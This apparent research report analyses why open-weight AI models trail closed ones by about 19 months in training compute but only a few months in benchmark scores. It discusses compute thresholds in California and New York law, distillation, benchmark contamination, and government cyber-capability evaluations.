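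California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention teachers or synthetic data, so the compute used to train a teacher or generate synthetic data probably doesn't count. On that reading, R1's 32B student would count as 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations with either teacher, far below the threshold.

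The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 took a different approach. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs, so training on text from an ordinary interface would have qualified, provided the smaller model had similar capabilities. The bill therefore covered a student model based on its teacher's legal status, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

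This is closer to the purpose of a safety law than any of the four sums, because a small model that can do the same dangerous things deserves the same attention however little it cost. But the $5 million test raises the accounting problem again. Suppose a closed teacher was trained with just over 10²⁶ operations and a developer distils it into Qwen2.5-32B. At about $2.6 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the student's whole training cost $9 million, which is over the limit. If the developer leaves out the pre-training that Alibaba paid for and counts only its own fine-tuning, the cost is about $5,000, a thousandth of the limit, and the law doesn't cover the model.

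Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. SB 53 has no clause on distilled models, so adopting its definition of a frontier model unchanged would remove the clause in New York's law, and a student model's legal status would again depend only on its own training compute.

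## Why compute-based and score-based lags differ

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about 19 months in training compute, but by 3 to 10 months in test scores, depending on the tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3 months on its capability index from January 2023 to October 2025, and 4 months, or 8 index points, from January to May 2026. The increase is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the 90% interval around the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months and the two studies averaged the lag in different ways. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Epoch AI put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

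### Two growth rates

The two lags differ partly because closed developers use more compute every year and also get more capability from each unit of it. Scores rise with both, but the compute-based lag reflects only the growth in compute.

Suppose the best closed model took R times as much compute as the best open-weight model of the same date, and closed developers get E times as much capability from each FLOP. (If open-weight developers are more efficient, E is below 1.) The closed lead in effective compute is then R × E. If compute at the closed frontier multiplies by gc every year and efficiency by ga, effective compute multiplies by gc × ga. Putting R × E and gc × ga into the formula for the compute-based lag gives

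score lag in months = 12 × ln(R × E) / ln(gc × ga)

If closed frontier models use ten times the training compute of equally efficient open-weight models, and compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, the compute-based lag is 17 months. The score-based lag is only 12 × 2.30 / 2.71, or 10 months, because efficiency gains also raise scores. The two lags therefore differ by seven months even when neither group of models is more efficient.

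The right value of ga is the rate of progress at the closed frontier, not the faster catch-up rate. The table shows what a tenfold compute gap implies at several published frontier rates, and how much more efficient open-weight developers would have to be for the score lag to be only 4 months.

| Efficiency growth a year (ga) | Score lag at equal efficiency | Open-weight advantage needed for 4 months |
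|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 12 months | 4.6x |
| 3x | 10 months | 4.1x |
| 6x | 8 months | 3.2x |
| 10x | 7 months | 2.7x |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the score lag, but even at 20x a year the lag is still 6 months. At 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, so a 4-month lag corresponds to an effective-compute gap of only 2.5x (15 to the power 4/12). Open-weight developers would therefore need to get about four times as much capability from each counted FLOP, which could equally reflect better methods or help that the count leaves out.

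### A check from index points

The 8-point gap gives the gap in effective compute by a different route, without any growth rate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on the published index and 1.05 units apart on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper. One unit is therefore about 23 points, and 8 points are about 0.35 units. With their average slope of k = 0.168,

effective-compute gap = exp(0.35 / 0.168) ≈ 8

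The lowest slope among Meta's three model families (0.12) gives a gap of 18x, and the highest (0.20) gives 6x. An 8x gap is far larger than the 2.5x calculated from the 4-month lag and close to the 10x gap in raw compute. If the gap is 8x, open-weight developers need to be only about 1.3 times as efficient as closed developers.

Both results start from the same index, but they disagree partly because of how Epoch AI decides that an open-weight model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refits the index to many random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counts as level if it beats the earlier leader in at least 5% of them, so a closed model can come out ahead in 94% of the resamples and still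 count as matched.

When Epoch AI instead required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. Under this stricter rule, open-weight models were at least five months behind when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, because it scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. The 8-point gap does not allow for statistical noise, so it corresponds to the six-month figure.

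The growth rate explains the rest. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.69 units a year after April 2024, or about 16 index points. At that rate, 8 points take six months. But with k at 0.168, that rate implies that effective compute grows about 61-fold a year, whereas the worked example assumed 15-fold.

| Measured gap | Growth in effective compute | Effective-compute gap | Open-weight advantage if R = 10 |
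|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15x a year | 2.5x | 4.1x |
| 6 months | 15x a year | 3.9x | 2.6x |
| 4 months | 61x a year | 3.9x | 2.5x |
| 6 months | 61x a year | 7.8x | 1.3x |
| 8 points | not needed | 8x | 1.3x |

The agreement between the last two rows doesn't confirm that effective compute grows 61-fold a year, because the slope k appears in both the size of the gap and the growth rate and so cancels out of the lag. An eight-point gap at 16 points a year is a six-month lag for any k. The slope matters only when converting that lag into compute, and it comes from Meta models that predate reasoning models. With k at 0.12, the effective-compute gap is 18x, which is larger than the compute gap, and open-weight developers would be less efficient than closed ones.

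One set of assumptions therefore requires a fourfold advantage, while other reasonable assumptions require almost none. R is just as uncertain, since the closed models that led the index in early 2026 have no published compute estimates. If training them took 30 times as much compute as training the best open-weight models, the advantage needed would be between 4x and 12x.

### Distillation and missing compute

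Distillation is the most plausible source of a real advantage. If it halves the training compute an open-weight developer needs, it shortens the score lag by two to three months, depending on which growth rate is right. A fivefold reduction shortens it by five to seven months. Reductions in this range could explain most or all of a fourfold advantage, though nobody has measured them for a leading open-weight model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their compute analysis because a teacher model's contribution could distort the relation between a model's final training run and its capability.

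Counting all training compute would probably widen the difference between the two lags, because closed developers likely do more uncounted reinforcement learning. Including it would lengthen the compute-based lag without changing the score-based lag. Missing compute could explain the shorter score-based lag only if most of it were on the open-weight side, for instance if developers used large unreleased models to generate training data for smaller released ones. DeepSeek's published GPU hours for R1 suggest that little such compute went uncounted in R1's post-training, but most developers publish nothing comparable.

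The compute records and the index also follow different models. Llama 3.1 405B still holds the open-weight compute record but scores only 129 on the index, 22 points below Kimi K2.6. Comparing the most capable model on each side instead of the largest doesn't bring the two lags closer. The compute ratio is still 11x, and compute for the most capable closed models grew so slowly in the year or so to August 2025 that an 11x increase would take 36 months at that rate. Using the same models for both measures can therefore lengthen the compute-based lag and widen the discrepancy.

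### Training for the tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the clearest sign that the choice of benchmarks shortens the score lag when it evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 Pro matched closed models from about two months earlier on DeepSeek's published results, but on CAISI's own tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

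The percentages below are from CAISI's evaluation. SMT 2025 is a mathematics competition, SWE-Bench Verified tests how well a model fixes software bugs, and PortBench tests how well it rewrites a program in another programming language. The cyber test has 285 hacking challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
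| SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CAISI's cyber test | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the others, for which DeepSeek had reported no scores. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also ran V4 Pro on chips it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so a configuration error is unlikely to explain the gap.

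Still, the six-month difference between the two sets of results can't all come from training on the tests. DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. GPQA and SMT are nearly saturated, which leaves little room for a gap to show. V4 Pro may also be worse at hacking and abstract puzzles than at science questions. CAISI gives five domains equal weight, and in this evaluation the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, so together they count for 40% of the total.

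The analysis of 17 benchmarks also found that the lag was about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. Part of that difference could be an artefact, because private testers often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve them with faults. That objection doesn't apply to CAISI. Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and says its 4-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

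If the true score lag is 8 months, the effective-compute gap is 6x even at the slower growth rate of 15x a year. Open-weight developers then need an advantage of only 1.6x to explain a tenfold compute gap. A true lag of this length is the best-supported explanation for much of the apparent fourfold advantage, and it doesn't assume that open-weight developers are especially skilled at training models.

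The reception of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how quickly a few rankings can change people's view of the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Axios suggested that the American lead, which US officials had put at 6 to 12 months, might have collapsed.

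In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that K3 may even outscore Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the ease of training for public benchmarks. A developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and use them for reinforcement learning. The preference for Fable 5 is only anecdotal, but it fits the pattern in CAISI's results.

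### Compute used when answering

Reasoning models also use compute on each answer, which no training total includes. Epoch AI's October 2025 data includes index scores for the same model at several limits on reasoning length:

| Model | No reasoning | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 | 138.2 | 139.0 | 139.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.0 | – | 142.4 | – |

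The gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points are worth about as much as 2.2 and 3.1 times the training compute, or roughly two and three months of frontier progress. The score lag would change that much only if one side's models reasoned at length and the other's didn't reason at all. In fact, the leading models on both sides reason. Differences in the length of their reasoning probably matter much less, since doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens added just 0.1 points. (GPT-5 even scored 1.5 points lower at high effort than at medium effort, so differences of this size may be noise.)

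The compute models use to answer questions may move the score-based lag by a month or two in either direction, but there's no good evidence that it accounts for much of the difference between the score-based and compute-based lags. CAISI controlled how many tokens each model could use and still measured a lag of eight months. Closed models also don't necessarily use less compute per answer. OpenAI sells Pro versions that use more, and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 1.6 points above the ordinary GPT-5.4.

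### Models that closed developers hold back

Both lags are usually measured between public releases, but closed developers may have finished their models much earlier. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also assume Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable. Some closed models are never released publicly.

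If closed developers wait four months on average before releasing a model, and open-weight developers release theirs immediately, the closed developers' real lead is about four months longer than the published lag. A score-based lag of 4 months would become 8, and a compute-based lag of 19 months would become 23. Unreleased models are therefore a reason to think both lags are too short, but they don't explain why the two differ.

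### Which lag to use

The score-based lag is the better guide to how long a new capability will stay under its developer's control, provided the tests cover that capability and, preferably, are private. A general index can be wrong by several months for a particular skill.

In cyber attacks, the measured lag depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did about as well as a model released almost seven months before it. With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network result as weaker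 evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed models.

A company that must fix its systems before attackers get such a model should plan on having a few months, rather than the 19 months suggested by the compute-based lag. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimates that one 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make almost twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 as with Opus 4.6, and about 70 times as many with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may compensate for some of the open-weight models' weakness.

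The compute-based lag is more useful for questions about resources. It indicates whether open-weight developers have shown that they can train at the scale of the largest closed runs, and when an open-weight model might cross a legal threshold stated in FLOP. Both lags are useful for assessing export controls. A short score-based lag shows that controls haven't kept a capability out of reach, though the country under controls may have relied partly on foreign models to reach it. A long compute-based lag shows a lack of large training runs, which could be due to a shortage of chips or a decision to use them for experiments instead.

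### If the compute gap widens

Suppose the compute gap is tenfold today, closed developers' compute keeps growing fivefold a year, open-weight developers' compute grows more slowly, and efficiency improves equally on both sides. The table below shows the gap and the lags after two years. One score-lag column assumes a starting lag of 4 months and 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, and the other assumes 6 months and 61-fold growth.

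| Open-weight compute growth a year | Compute gap | Compute-based lag | Score lag, from 4 months | Score lag, from 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 10x | 17 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3x | 28x | 25 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1.7x | 87x | 33 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| none | 250x | 41 months | 18 months | 15 months |

The 1.7x row uses the rate at which compute grew between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5. Both lags get longer in every row where the gap widens, but the score lag grows more slowly because better methods keep helping open-weight developers too.

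Past results are a reason for caution about this forecast. Between July 2024 and August 2025, the compute gap between the best open-weight and closed models shifted by a factor of about 20 in favour of closed models. The formula would have predicted an extra 9 to 13 months of score lag, but the gap on the index grew from 0.9 to 4.2 points, equivalent to between two and three months. If the compute estimates are right, open-weight developers' relative efficiency improved about eightfold in that time.

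Much of that improvement probably came from a switch from Meta's large dense model to sparse models with reasoning training. Open-weight developers have now made that switch, so the improvement may be hard to repeat. A further twentyfold change in the compute gap could therefore affect scores more than the last one did.

Researchers disagree on whether the score lag is growing. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era of development, and found that the time halves from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months for early reasoning models and about 5 to 6 months for recent coding agents. But they have only three eras, and they chose different tests for each. AISI's 4 to 7 months in cyber is also shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. In contrast, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes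 CAISI's results as showing a gap that widens over time.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows why differences between compute-based and score-based lags can persist even when everyone has good data. It compares a developer whose compute spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods, but the compute gap between them widens forever. Whether the performance gap also lasts depends on how one measures it.

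If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, both developers eventually get close to it and the gap disappears. If the measure is proportional to the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues' capability scale roughly is, the gap keeps growing. Under mild conditions, the dividing line for unbounded measures is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than that.

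Suppose closed models improve by 0.69 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, while open-weight models start 0.35 units behind and improve by 0.50 units a year. Both take a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty one unit above the best closed model's starting level.

| Year | Closed score | Open-weight score | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 53% | 14% | 11 months |
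| 3 | 96% | 61% | 16 months |
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 23 months |

The score gap on this benchmark widens and then almost closes, while the lag in months nearly quadruples over the same period. Fogelson and colleagues stress that a gap on a bounded measure can grow for a long time before it shrinks, so their result does not imply that the gap will shrink in the next few years.

The right measure depends on what the model is for. If a task has many steps and each must succeed, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. A model that gets 99% of steps right manages 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right manages 139. They score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can do tasks twice as long. This may partly explain why AISI found a longer lag on its network attack task than on its short tasks. In chess, by contrast,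 a human opponent loses to both a phone and a supercomputer, so the supercomputer's better play makes no difference to them.

Some dangerous capabilities resemble chess in this respect, because most of the harm is possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold. For these capabilities, a wider compute gap delays open-weight models but doesn't stop them. If today's gap in effective compute is 2.5x to 8x and methods improve 3x a year, open-weight developers would match today's best closed models in 10 to 23 months even if their compute stopped growing. If their compute also grew 3x a year, it would take 5 to 11 months.
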